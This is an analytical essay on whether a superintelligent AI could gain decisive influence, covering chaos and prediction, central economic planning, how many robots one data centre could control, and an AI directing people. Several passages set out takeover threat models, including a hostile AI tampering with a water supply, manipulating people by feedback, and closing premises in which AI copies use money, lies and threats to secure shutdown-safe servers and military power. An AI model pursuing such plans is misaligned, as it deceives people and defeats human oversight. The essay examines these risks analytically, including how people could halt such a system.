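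Another reply is that the argument proves too much. Chaos is common, chaotic systems are unpredictable, and plans require prediction. If that were enough to make a superintelligence ineffective, it would make people ineffective too, yet people have landed on the Moon and spend winters in Antarctica. Showing that chaos will stop a superintelligence requires showing that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns worth finding, and ruling out every way of avoiding or altering the chaotic parts. Nobody has done either, and continuing scientific progress suggests that many patterns remain. The reply does not establish how large a superintelligence's advantage would be. For decisive influence, though, a superintelligence only has to predict better than its opponents, whose forecasts are also limited by chaos.

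Finally, a player who cares only about the score can change the machine, for example by steering the ball with a magnet or blocking the gap between the flippers. Industry routinely does the same. A factory roof keeps rain off the work underneath, and traffic engineers try to design roads that prevent chaotic stop-and-go patterns.

### Replacing prediction with correction

As with the welding robot, feedback control reduces how much the planner has to predict. A branch of control theory gives the minimum amount of measurement it needs. Suppose the player could nudge the pinball at every bounce to keep it near an intended path. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, study a simple equation that can stand for this situation:

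Xₙ₊₁ = aXₙ + Zₙ − Uₙ.

Here Xₙ is the ball's distance from its path at bounce n, and a is the factor by which each bounce multiplies errors. Zₙ is a new random disturbance and Uₙ is the player's correction. The player sees the ball only through a sensor, which sends one of M possible messages at each bounce.

Suppose a = 5 and the player knows the ball is within a distance C of the path. The sensor divides that range into M equal parts and reports which one contains the ball. The player corrects as if the ball were in the middle of that part, which leaves an error of at most C/M. The next bounce multiplies the error by five and adds a disturbance of at most B, so the ball is then within 5C/M + B of the path.

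With five messages this comes to C + B, so the uncertainty grows at every bounce. With six it settles at 6B. If each bounce adds up to a tenth of a millimetre of random error, a sensor with six possible messages can keep the ball within about 0.6 millimetres of its path indefinitely. Kostina and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient number of messages is always the whole-number part of a, plus one. This holds even if the disturbances have no fixed maximum, as long as very large ones are rare enough. In that case, their controller checks from time to time whether the ball has left the expected range, and if it has, searches ever larger ranges until it finds the ball.

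Choosing among six messages takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If the length of the message can vary, the average can fall to log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits per bounce, but no lower. Control theorists call this result the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that for a linear system with several changing quantities, the minimum is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors in the directions where errors grow. Directions where errors shrink need no measurement.

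The figure of 2.3 bits holds only while the pinball stays close to its intended path, because the ball's motion is not linear. Bringing back a ball that has strayed far is a different problem. Heninger's factor of five is also a minimum, so a real table would need somewhat more than 2.3 bits.

Even so, the theorem explains why control can succeed where prediction fails. To predict 12 bounces ahead, an observer needs about 28 bits of information about the ball's starting position, and the last few bits describe distances the size of an atom. A player who corrects the ball's path also needs about 28 bits over 12 bounces, but gets about 2.3 of them at each bounce. Each measurement then only has to resolve tenths of a millimetre, which an ordinary camera can do.

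A ball moving at a metre per second crosses the gap 20 times a second, so the sensor only has to send fewer than 50 bits per second. The harder requirement is an actuator that can act in time. If the correction comes three bounces late, an error of a tenth of a millimetre has already grown to more than a centimetre. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gives a similar condition for controlling a chaotic system. Someone has to be able to apply the same kind of push that disturbs the system, and to do so before the error has grown too large.

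Speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. Fusion experiments confine a turbulent plasma with magnetic coils, which fairly simple controllers adjust many times a second. A rigid pendulum will even balance upside down without any sensor if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough.

A lack of actuators limits control of the weather. AI Impacts regards the weather as partly controllable, since people can seed clouds with particles, but they would have to adjust the seeding every day as new errors grew. These errors begin in rising air all over the world, and nobody has equipment that can act on more than a small part of that air.

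Some critics of Heninger argue that a planner could steer a system that is sensitive to small disturbances, because it should also respond to small, well-aimed pushes. That is true in principle, but the planner has to know where to push and has to keep measuring and pushing. Other people may also be correcting the same system in the opposite direction. If a hostile AI made a small change to a city's water supply and then lost contact, the engineers who read the gauges every hour would probably undo it without learning the cause.

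### Predicting people

Most plans depend on people as well as machines and weather. *Chaos in Humans* reviews experiments that found chaotic activity in single neurons, in small networks of neurons and in the sense organs of animals. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell normally fires chaotically, but settles into a regular rhythm when the animal detects a smell it has learned. During an epileptic seizure, recordings from the whole human brain are clearly chaotic, and an observer loses one bit of information about the brain's state every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. For normal brain activity, researchers disagree about whether the irregular signals are chaos or noise.

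AI Impacts infers that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second wherever the activity is chaotic. If so, an AI could not rehearse a conversation on a simulated copy of its victim and rely on the real person to respond the same way. The inference is plausible but unproven, because AI Impacts did not find chaos at every level from atoms up to behaviour, and the brain may average out the small fluctuations at some level in between. Much of what people do is still predictable. For example, nearly everyone who works at a power station will turn up for their next shift.

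The limit also offers less protection against manipulation than AI Impacts suggests. Swindlers manipulate people without simulating their neurons. They say something, watch the reaction and adjust what they say next. This is feedback control, and it requires them to get only the outcome right, not every thought that leads to it. Chaos gives more protection to a person whom the manipulator can reach only once, because the manipulator can't correct a bad guess.

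Large groups of people are also harder to predict because people respond to forecasts. A trader who discovers a pattern in share prices buys and sells on it until it disappears. AI Impacts therefore doubts that chaos is the best way to understand markets. An AI system that traded on its own forecasts on a large scale would likewise change the prices it was trying to predict.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that superintelligence would be less of an advantage in leadership than in technical work, because long-range prediction is difficult. As AI Impacts summarises their case, intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, while long-term success depends on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude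 that human leaders with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

AI Impacts accepts that each extra unit of intelligence may bring less benefit over long periods, but rejects the conclusion. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is difficult, and many things people do badly are not inherently unpredictable. The Swedish data are weak evidence of how much a superintelligent leader could achieve, because voters and company boards choose leaders partly for charm, connections and ambition.

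## Could one planner gather the knowledge an economy runs on?

A planner that adjusts its plans needs up-to-date knowledge, and in an economy millions of people each hold a small part of that knowledge. Economists have argued for a century about whether one planner could collect enough of it to direct everything.

The dispute began in 1920, when the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state that owned every mine and factory would have no market prices for machines and raw materials, so it could not tell which of two ways of making a product wasted less. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a well-informed planning board could set the prices itself. Lange's board would start with arbitrary prices, then raise them for goods that ran short and lower them for goods that piled up, until supply met demand.

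Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, doubted that a central planning board could be well informed. He accepted that a committee of experts might command the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on people knowing that a machine stands idle this week, or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Such facts change daily, and often only the person on the spot knows them. Prices let others benefit from this knowledge without having it. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and buyers use less of it, though hardly any of them know about the mine.

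Hayek's objection raises three problems that need separate answers. The calculation may be too large for any computer. The data may not reach the planner, or may be false when it arrives. And some of the knowledge people use in their work may be impossible to put into a report.

### A plan small enough to solve by hand

Linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped to invent, is a method for getting the most out of scarce inputs. Suppose a workshop has 100 planks and 80 hours of labour. A table takes 4 planks and 2 hours, and a chair takes 1 plank and 2 hours. The planner values a table at 5 points and a chair at 2. With t tables and c chairs, the task is to make 5t + 2c as large as possible while

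4t + c ≤ 100 (planks)

2t + 2c ≤ 80 (hours).

Because everything here is linear, the planner only has to check the corners, which are the plans that reach two limits at once. Making no tables or no chairs also counts as a limit. Apart from making nothing, there are three corners.

| Plan | Planks used | Hours used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tables, no chairs | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 20 tables, 20 chairs | 100 | 80 | 140 |
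| No tables, 40 chairs | 40 | 80 | 80 |

The solution also gives each input a price. One more plank would raise the value of the best plan from 140 points to 141, and one more hour would raise it to 140.5, so a plank is worth 1 point and an hour half a point. Lange's board could find these prices by trial and error. If it charged only half a point for a plank, a table worth 5 points would take only 3 points of inputs to make. Every workshop would want to make more tables, planks would run short, and the board would raise their price.

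The planner could not work out the values of 5 and 2 from any amount of data about planks and hours. If people wanted chairs so badly that each was worth 6 points, the best plan would be 40 chairs and no tables.

### Twelve million products

The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long it would take to plan the Soviet economy in this way in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). He started from a count of 12 million distinct products in 1983. A coat in Moscow is no use to a buyer in Smolensk, so the plan has to treat identical coats in the two cities as different goods. Even with only a thousand locations, the planner has to choose 12 billion quantities.

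With the best methods Shalizi knew of, the guaranteed number of arithmetic steps grows roughly as n³·⁵, where n is the number of quantities, so a thousand times as many quantities take about 30 billion times as long. Shalizi generously imagined a computer that could solve the problem for 12 million quantities in one second. That computer would need about a thousand years for 12 billion. It would not help if the planner set only prices and let factories choose the quantities, because as far as anyone knows, the best prices are as hard to compute as the plan. He concluded that planning works within limited domains, such as a firm, but that planning a whole economy would be intractable for the foreseeable future.

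His estimate of a thousand years is probably far too pessimistic, because his formula, like the theorems on classical planning, has to cover the worst case. For 12 million quantities it allows for more than 10²⁴ steps, yet by his own account a desktop computer could already solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, which would take many billions of times fewer steps. The calculation is easier for a real economy because most products use only a few of the possible inputs. A bakery, for example, uses flour and electricity but no ball bearings. In a table of every product against every possible input, nearly all the entries are zero.

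Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* makes use of those zeros. His method repeatedly moves resources from products that exceed their targets to products that fall short. If each of a million products needs about a hundred direct inputs, he estimates 10 to 100 billion steps, which a single modern AI chip could perform in under a second. The method is designed to find a well-balanced plan, which may not be the best one. In trials on invented economies, the first version left resources unused. The method also assumes that only one industry makes each product, so it doesn't address how to choose between two ways of making something, which was Mises's original concern.

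Methods for full linear programmes have improved too. *PDLP* (2025) tests a newer method on problems with up to 6.3 billion non-zero entries and reports that it compares favourably with a leading commercial program. A plan for 12 million products, each with a hundred inputs, would have 1.2 billion such entries. Shalizi's version with a thousand locations would have about 1.2 trillion, roughly 190 times the largest test. *D-PDLP* (2026) extends the method to many graphics processors working together, so a site with hundreds of thousands of chips might close much of that gap.

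Fixed costs are harder to plan for. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs fuel and a crew however few passengers it carries, and no plan can include half a flight. Shalizi notes that no general method handles such problems efficiently. But as with haulage routes, a good approximate answer may be enough. Markets do not solve these problems exactly either, and they tend to produce monopolies in industries with high fixed costs.

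About thirty years after his first essay on the subject, Lange wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, although he admitted that some economies might be too complex for any machine. The idea has never been properly tested. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for Soviet planning in 1962, but the authorities balked at the price. Chile's socialist government tried to manage its economy by telex from 1971 until the 1973 coup ended the attempt. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which is sympathetic to planning, treats the question of computation as settled even among opponents, but accepts the other half of Hayek's objection, that the planner would not know what to compute.

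### Getting true figures to the planner

Sending the figures is the easy part. One 64-bit number every minute for each of Shalizi's 12 billion local quantities comes to about 13 gigabits per second, far less than daily updates to the map of the Earth's surface would need. Hayek expected a central authority to work from statistics, which lump together items that differ in place and quality. A computer can keep a separate record of every pallet in every warehouse, so this part of his argument is much weaker where scanners are in place.

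False reports are a harder problem. A factory manager whose superiors set next year's target from this year's report has good reason to understate what the factory can make, and Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy. Meters and cameras would help by showing how much steel a mill produces, whatever its manager reports, but they wouldn't show how much it could produce if the manager tried harder.

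### When head office knows as much as the manager

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist stays upright by making small corrections with the handlebars, but few cyclists could describe them. Tacit knowledge is know-how of this kind, which people use but have not written down, so a planner cannot get it from a report.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can transfer much of this knowledge anyway. AI systems can read archives and paper records that managers seldom had time to search. They can pick up know-how by observation, for example from self-driving car data or transcripts of the best staff handling customers. They also find patterns that no person could list, such as the signs of a fraudulent payment.

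The two economists model the consequences. In their running example, two managers each run a café and a head office can coordinate them. Everyone puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and puts in more if they can keep more of the result. The three divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each of them the average of what they would add by joining the business, taken over every order in which the three could join.

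Let V be what a little extra effort by one manager adds when she works with head office and only her own café. If she owns the café, she can also run it without head office, and her effort then adds a fraction α of V. If head office owns both cafés, coordination multiplies V by λ, but without head office she earns nothing. She joins before head office in half of the possible orders, and in a sixth of them she joins when only head office is there. In the rest she joins last, which pays her the same under both arrangements. Her remaining reward for extra effort is therefore

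V/6 + αV/2 if she owns the café, and

λV/6 if head office owns it.

The second amount is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Head office also has at least as strong an incentive when it owns everything, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. If the manager could produce a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the value by more than 60% to meet this condition.

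The model represents Hayek's argument by assuming that café managers have knowledge they cannot hand over to head office. Head office then gains nothing from controlling a second café without its manager, so it is better for the managers to own their cafés. If AI lets head office acquire that knowledge along with the building, the condition above applies again.

Head office can also fail because it has too much to attend to. With N cafés, of which it can handle only K, the condition becomes

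λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With a hundred cafés and α still at a fifth, coordination has to multiply the value by about 2.4 if head office can handle fifty cafés, but only by about 1.2 if it can handle them all. More computing power directly raises K.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They cite early cases from retail. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These trends fit the prediction, but they began long before modern AI and may have other causes.

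The model assumes that the knowledge can be moved, which Hayek's followers dispute. It also concerns how a firm divides power between its head office and its branches, a much smaller question than whether one planner could replace the market. Walmart's suppliers can refuse to sell to it and its customers can shop elsewhere, so its planners learn from choices they do not control. As Shalizi notes, pursuing profit also gives a firm a clear goal, which the planner of a whole economy lacks. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect some decisions to stay local, for instance where cases are too rare to produce much data.

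### The bank manager and the Walkman

The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, rejects their conclusion. Its main example is a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower. She responds to his posture, his rhythm of speech and changes since earlier meetings, but she could not list all these cues. An AI system could learn from recordings of such meetings, but somebody would have to decide what to record. According to the institute, that decision already requires the judgement the system is supposed to learn. The institute does not accept self-driving cars as a counterexample, because driving mostly involves seeing and moving, whereas lending involves other people's intentions.

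The example is less convincing than it first appears, because the bank needs to know which borrowers will repay, and a system could predict that without experiencing the meeting as the manager does. The bank can check the system's predictions and the manager's against what borrowers later did, although it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Continuous video would also leave out far fewer cues than a list drawn up in advance.

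The institute has a stronger argument when it says that some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Sony launched the Walkman in 1979 although its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People came to want one partly because it existed. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) similarly distinguishes allocating known goods from discovering new ones. The furniture workshop's planner can find the best mix of tables and chairs, but the equations cannot include a product that nobody has thought of.

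The Walkman example does not show that discovery needs a market. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita made that decision from the top, overruling the rest of his company. A central planner could also make a small batch of something new and see who wanted it. But if a single planner fails to see the point of a product, there is no rival to try it.

### Practice needs feedback from the world

The same reasoning applies to how an AI system becomes skilled. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a data centre full of automated AI researchers would not quickly become superhuman at everything. Getting good at most tasks takes practice on real problems, with a reliable sign of success. Programmers have left enormous amounts of working code, but people who negotiate deals or manage restaurants leave mostly descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess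 program on commentary instead of games.

Learning more efficiently from each example does not help if there are no examples. Reed also doubts that simulation can fill the gap, since the simulator's builders would have to know in advance how customers and rivals respond. Without outside feedback, the system would improve on its own tests and wrongly count this as progress at the work itself. He gives the example of programming, where software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

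Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess. It is still a good argument against a sealed data centre, but it is much weaker against a data centre that sends instructions to robots and workers, because every instruction produces feedback, as with the builder coached by phone. A million such workers would produce eight million hours of recordings in an eight-hour day, as much as a hundred working lifetimes, and every copy of the system could learn from them. Reed agrees that deployment would supply the missing data, and suggests that an AI company could build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors.

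He expects this to be slow and expensive, and he has a point about speed, because more sensors cannot make results arrive sooner. It takes three years to learn whether a lender judged a three-year loan well. Companies may also refuse to share their recordings, and tasks change as AI takes over parts of them. Where results arrive within minutes, as in welding or packing, wide deployment could close the gap much sooner.

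Reed makes an exception for programming and for some marketing, communications and legal work, where an AI company gets feedback from its own business. An AI would need similar skills to break into computers and win over allies. So missing data is a better reason to doubt that an AI could soon run an economy than to doubt that it could gain decisive influence.

### Which obstacles more computing power removes

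More computing power removes most of the first obstacle, the calculation, though fixed costs would still force the planner to approximate. It helps less with gathering data. A larger data centre could interpret more video, but people or robots would have to install the cameras, and managers could still hide what their factories can do. For knowledge that exists only in use, better chips and algorithms could extract more skill from each hour of recorded work, but somebody would still have to do the work before the planner could learn from it.

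An AI system could avoid much of the problem by trading. If it buys steel at the market price, it benefits from what the steelmakers know without having to learn it, as any firm does. It would lose that advantage if it got rid of the people whose choices set the prices. It would then have to plan for itself. Its goal would be simpler than the Soviet planners' because it would only have to keep machines running, not meet the wishes of millions of consumers. But it would still need the know-how of the people who used to run the steelworks.

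## How many robots could one data centre control at once?

Even a planner with all the steelworkers' know-how would need machines to do their work, and its instructions would have to reach each machine in time. With today's chips and robot models, one of the largest data centres could plan the movements of roughly three million robots if each robot handled its own quickest reactions.

### Slow planning and fast movement

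A robot carrying a crate across a warehouse has to choose where to put it, and constantly adjust its motors so that it doesn't drop the crate or fall over. Engineers often divide this work between two layers of software. The planning layer uses camera images to work out what to do next, and updates its plan a few times a second. The action layer follows that plan until a new one arrives, sending commands to the motors hundreds of times a second.

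Humanoid robots from the American company Figure work this way. In Figure's *Helix*, the planning model updates seven to nine times a second and the action layer 200 times. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a further layer, which handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. That layer has only 10 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas planning models have billions.

Separating the layers also saves computing. In the *Leap-VLA* (2026) experiments, a system that ran both layers for every movement took 73.9 milliseconds each time on one graphics chip. A robot that needed a new movement every 50 milliseconds would have required 148% of the chip's time, more than one chip can provide. With the layers separate, the wait for a movement fell to 26.7 milliseconds.

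The large planning model can therefore run in a data centre while the small action layer stays on the robot. Google built its robot model this way. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the part in the cloud responds in under 160 milliseconds, and a smaller part on the robot's computer turns the response into movements. Going from camera image to commands takes about 250 milliseconds, but each response covers several movements, so the robot can still make 50 a second.

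This arrangement only helps if the robot can keep moving while it waits. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) modelled a robot that has to download the server's intermediate results before it can finish each calculation. The download alone would take 44 milliseconds over the latest Wi-Fi and 258 over a 5G mobile network. Doing the whole calculation on the server was always faster than splitting it, and doing it all on the robot was usually faster too.

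### Seven robots on one chip

In *Where Does a Robot Think*, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, tested how many robots a single chip can plan for (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026). It ran DreamZero, a robot model with 14 billion parameters, on a B300, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. DreamZero generates a short video of what should happen next and derives the robot's movements from it. Each output covers the next 1.6 seconds, so the robot stops mid-movement if the following output takes longer than that.

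The chip served the robots in turn. With seven robots, the most it could handle, 99% of the answers arrived within 1.16 seconds and none missed the deadline. The slowest answers matter more than the average because one late answer is enough to stop a robot.

The result depends on two favourable assumptions. The round-trip network delay was only 10 milliseconds, which requires the chip to be close to the robots. The testers also made the model refine its video in a single step, without the retraining that Nvidia uses to make this shortcut work. They acknowledge that they did not check how well the robots did their work, so a version that did the job properly might need more computing and serve fewer robots.

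Other researchers found similar numbers for smaller models that produce movements directly, without generating a video. *Analysis of Multi-Client Inference Techniques for Vision-Language-Action Models* (de Lasa, Mofayezi and colleagues, 2026) measured three such models and found that a chip serving one robot is usually idle more than 80% of the time, because the robot takes far longer to move than the chip takes to calculate. If robots simply take turns, one chip can serve about five to ten of them.

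Better scheduling raises the number of robots each chip can serve. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) served 64 robots with eight different models on a four-chip server, or 16 robots per chip, and met the deadline for 98% of requests. Their system can interpret one robot's images while it generates another robot's movements because the two stages strain different parts of the chip. In tests with one model at a time, this served on average 1.5 times as many robots as running the stages one after the other.

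Chiam and colleagues expect much larger gains for these smaller models. They argue that a chip can process many robots' requests as one batch in little more time than it takes to process one. Measurements by de Lasa and colleagues only partly support this. Batching helped the stage that generates movements, but the stage that interprets images already used the chip's arithmetic units heavily when serving one robot, so adding robots to the batch mostly made that stage take longer.

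### From one chip to a whole site

A chip like the B300 draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts. Suppose each chip needs 2 kilowatts once its share of the surrounding equipment is included. Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, would then have room for about 470,000 chips, and at seven robots per chip it could serve

946,000 kW ÷ 2 kW × 7 ≈ 3.3 million robots.

This assumes that the site does nothing else and that every chip performs as well as the one in the test. The total also depends heavily on the size of the model. Jiang and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, calculated that a robot model with 81 billion parameters would produce 9.6 results a second on a data-centre chip, compared with 314 for one with 2.7 billion. The larger model would be 30 times the size and about 33 times slower. These figures are theoretical upper limits. In the one case they checked, a well-written program reached 73% to 83% of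 the limit, but the ratio between large and small models should hold roughly in practice.

| Model | Robots per chip | Robots per site |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero as tested, 14 billion parameters | 7 | 3.3 million |
| Ten times as large | 0.7 | 330,000 |
| One trillion parameters | 0.1 | 46,000 |
| Models of about 1 to 5 billion parameters, with better scheduling | 16 | 7.6 million |

The largest language models already have trillions of parameters. If a robot needed a planner of that size, about ten chips would have to work together to answer it in time. The estimate would be lower for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each request, as many large language models do. Faster chips and better software would raise every number in the table. The last row comes from tests on different chips, so it is only a rough guide to what a B300 could do.

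Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and installed more than 600,000 that year. One data centre could therefore plan for two-thirds as many robots as factories now have. But most industrial robots repeat movements that engineers have programmed, and small computers in the factory control them well.

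Humanoid robots are much rarer. The federation counted only about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*. At seven robots per chip, a thousand chips could serve all of them. They would fill 14 racks and draw about 2 megawatts. Suitable robots are currently much scarcer than the chips needed to plan for them.

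The fleet would be small compared with the human workforce. UN News (2026) reports world unemployment of 4.9%, or 186 million people, which implies that about 3.6 billion people have work. The site could serve one robot for every 1,100 of them. Robots can work at night, so each might work up to four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, but the fleet would still supply less than half a per cent of the world's working hours.

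Planning for one robot per worker would take about a thousand gigawatts, twice Epoch AI's figure of roughly 500 for the entire US power system. With present technology, a single site is therefore far too small to run the world's economy through robots alone. Decisive influence might take far fewer robots. Three million would outnumber the active soldiers of any country, although robots that can pack boxes can't necessarily fight.

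### How far away the site can be

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a data centre 10,000 kilometres from a robot adds at least 100 milliseconds to each round trip. Detours in the cable route and equipment along it add more delay.

The planning layer can tolerate this. If the round trip in the SemiAnalysis test took 100 milliseconds instead of 10, 99% of answers would arrive within 1.25 seconds instead of 1.16, still well below 1.6 seconds. Even if the site were on the opposite side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away, 99% would arrive within 1.35 seconds.

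The action layer has much less time. A loop that runs 500 times a second has 2 milliseconds for each cycle. A signal would take all of that time to reach a data centre 200 kilometres away and return, leaving none for computing.

| Updates per second | Time for each | Greatest distance before any computing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (planning) | 125 milliseconds | 12,500 km |
| 200 (joint movements) | 5 milliseconds | 500 km |
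| 500 | 2 milliseconds | 200 km |
| 1,000 (balance) | 1 millisecond | 100 km |

Even these distances are too long for a wireless connection. Jiang and colleagues assume a delay of 2.5 milliseconds each way for the latest Wi-Fi, so a server in the next room could not run the 500-per-second loop wirelessly. As with the pinball, the error grows before a late correction arrives.

At the planning layer, the effect of a delay depends on whether the robot waits for each answer. In the *vla.cpp* (2026) experiments, a robot arm made 25 movements in 1.25 seconds, then stood still until the next 25 arrived. When the round trip lengthened from 0.11 seconds to 3.65, the arm slowed from 17.7 movements a second to 5. Adding 100 milliseconds to the shortest round trip would slow it by only about 7%.

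A robot that doesn't wait acts on a plan made from an old picture. In 100 milliseconds, a parcel on a conveyor belt moving at half a metre per second travels five centimetres. The action layer has to detect this movement with the robot's own camera and correct for it.

In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to tolerate delays by combining a large model in the cloud with a small one on the robot. During training, they gave the large model both current and out-of-date images, always gave the small one the current image, and taught the pair to produce the right movement for the present moment. This encouraged the large model to handle things that change slowly, such as the goal, and left the small one to correct the details.

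With an extra second of delay, the robot arm still succeeded in eight out of ten trials when the scene stayed still and in seven out of ten when it changed. An earlier method designed to cope with delays failed every time. Ten trials are very few, but simulations also favoured the new method. When the large model's images were up to 40 steps old, the new method succeeded 64% to 78% of the time, depending on the type of task, and the earlier one at most 6%.

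Without such training, even short delays can do harm. In *Offload or Overload* (2026), an irregular network delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way cut a robot model's success rate from 80% to 70%. A faster chip can make up for the loss, but a planner that usually answers in time may not work as well from another continent.

### Bandwidth and lost connections

The robots also have to send what their cameras see. One set of three small, compressed images takes about 0.4 megabits, based on the transmission rates that Jiang and colleagues calculate for mobile networks. If each of 3.3 million robots sent one set every 1.6 seconds, the data centre would receive about 0.8 terabits per second, far less than the 47 terabits per second needed to update a map of the Earth's surface daily. If each robot sent continuous video at an assumed 5 megabits per second, the total would be about 17 terabits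 per second.

The radio link inside the factory is more likely to cause trouble. A thousand robots streaming video at that rate would need 5 gigabits per second, while Jiang and colleagues assume the latest Wi-Fi can upload 2 gigabits per second. *Offload or Overload* also reports measured Wi-Fi delays rising from a few milliseconds on an idle network to tens of milliseconds on a busy one. Chiam and colleagues point out that makers of mobile chips have traditionally favoured downloads, whereas robots mostly upload. A robot that moves from one transmitter to the next can also lose its connection long enough to miss a deadline.

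Every robot therefore needs a safe fallback for when the data centre stops responding. Chiam and colleagues recommend timers that detect a lost connection and a limit on how old a plan can be before the robot stops following it. A simple program on the robot then takes over. A welding robot might switch off its torch and stay still, but a humanoid on a staircase has to keep balancing, which is another reason to leave the action layer on board.

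Rare faults happen often in a large fleet. At one request every 1.6 seconds per robot, 3.3 million robots make about 2 million requests a second. If one answer in a million came late, about two robots would stall every second. Most would merely pause, but on an assembly line one stalled robot can hold up all the others.

### What happens when the site fails

If the whole data centre stopped, its robots would have at most 1.6 seconds of movement left. Within two seconds, 3.3 million machines would be standing still or running their emergency programs.

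Backup generators protect against only some causes of failure. Plans for one of Anthropic's data centres include 238 diesel generators, but Epoch AI notes that a site with gigawatts of diesel power could reach a US pollution threshold within a few hours of use, so operators keep diesel for short emergencies. Generators also don't help if a cable is cut or if a faulty software update sends the same bad plan to every robot at once.

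A second site would remove much of this risk. Because the planning layer can tolerate a delay of 100 milliseconds, the second site could be on another continent, with a different power grid and different weather. But each site would have to keep half its chips free to take over from the other, so together they could safely serve only as many robots as one site at full capacity.

Adamopoulos and colleagues instead propose giving each factory its own small server. This keeps the delay short, and an outage stops at most one factory. A distant data centre could still train the models and decide what each factory should make.

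The vulnerability of a single site would help people stop a hostile AI. They could halt the entire fleet by cutting the site's cables, without entering any factories, unless the system had already spread its planning over many sites.

### Robots that carry the whole model

Some companies avoid the network. Figure, for example, runs its entire model on the robot, including the planning layer. Physical Intelligence instead runs its 5-billion-parameter model π0.7 on a single data-centre chip outside the robot. Chiam and colleagues expect large developers such as Nvidia and Google to put the heavy planning in data centres, and smaller companies with narrow tasks to start with on-board computers.

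Electricity is the main obstacle to running a large model on a robot. A humanoid's battery stores about 2 kilowatt-hours, and the robot normally draws a few hundred watts. A B300 would drain that battery in little more than an hour and would need liquid cooling. Robot makers instead use chips such as Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which draws 40 to 130 watts but has only about a fourteenth of the B300's computing power. Even so, Adamopoulos and colleagues cite an estimate that running the model on the robot can shorten its working time by up to 45%.

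A Jetson Thor on the robot is fast enough for small models. Jiang and colleagues calculate that it could produce 19 results a second with a 2.7-billion-parameter model, but only about two with a 16.7-billion-parameter one. Chiam and colleagues estimate that DreamZero would produce less than one. They also calculate that sharing a data-centre chip requires a smaller amount of advanced silicon than giving each robot its own chip, but only if more than about seven robots share it. In their own test the chip served exactly seven, so the reason to share one for DreamZero is that the model would run too slowly on the robot, not that sharing saves silicon.

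If the robots do most of their own planning, a data centre can direct many more of them. Suppose each robot needed only one instruction a minute, such as to unload a particular lorry, and each instruction took as much computing as one of DreamZero's answers. The site that could plan every movement for 3.3 million robots could then direct about 120 million. Between instructions, each robot would have to handle whatever happened with the smaller model it carried. If the site failed, the robots could finish the jobs they had already started.

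## Could an AI rely on people to carry out its plans?

People can already work out the steps of a task for themselves, as a robot with its own small planner would have to. A worker told to unload a lorry needs no further instruction until the lorry is empty. If instructing a person took as much computing as instructing such a robot, one of the largest data centres could direct about 120 million people, at one instruction a minute each. A lack of computing would therefore not stop an AI from using people to carry out its plans. But it would need people who agreed to help, or who didn't realise that they were helping an AI.

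### Taking over through the internet

Karnofsky's post on Cold Takes compares AI systems without bodies to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet. If those people wanted to bring down our civilisation and could reach us only through the internet, he thinks we should still worry. His argument rests on five premises:

- AI systems can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, and hundreds of millions of copies can run at once.
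- The copies earn money, for example by trading or inventing things, and spend it on hardware for more copies. Their economy could end up at least as large as the human one.
- Money, promises, lies and threats win them enough human help to obtain property and servers that are safe from shutdown.
- They then build or take over enough military power to defeat everyone else before anyone stops them.
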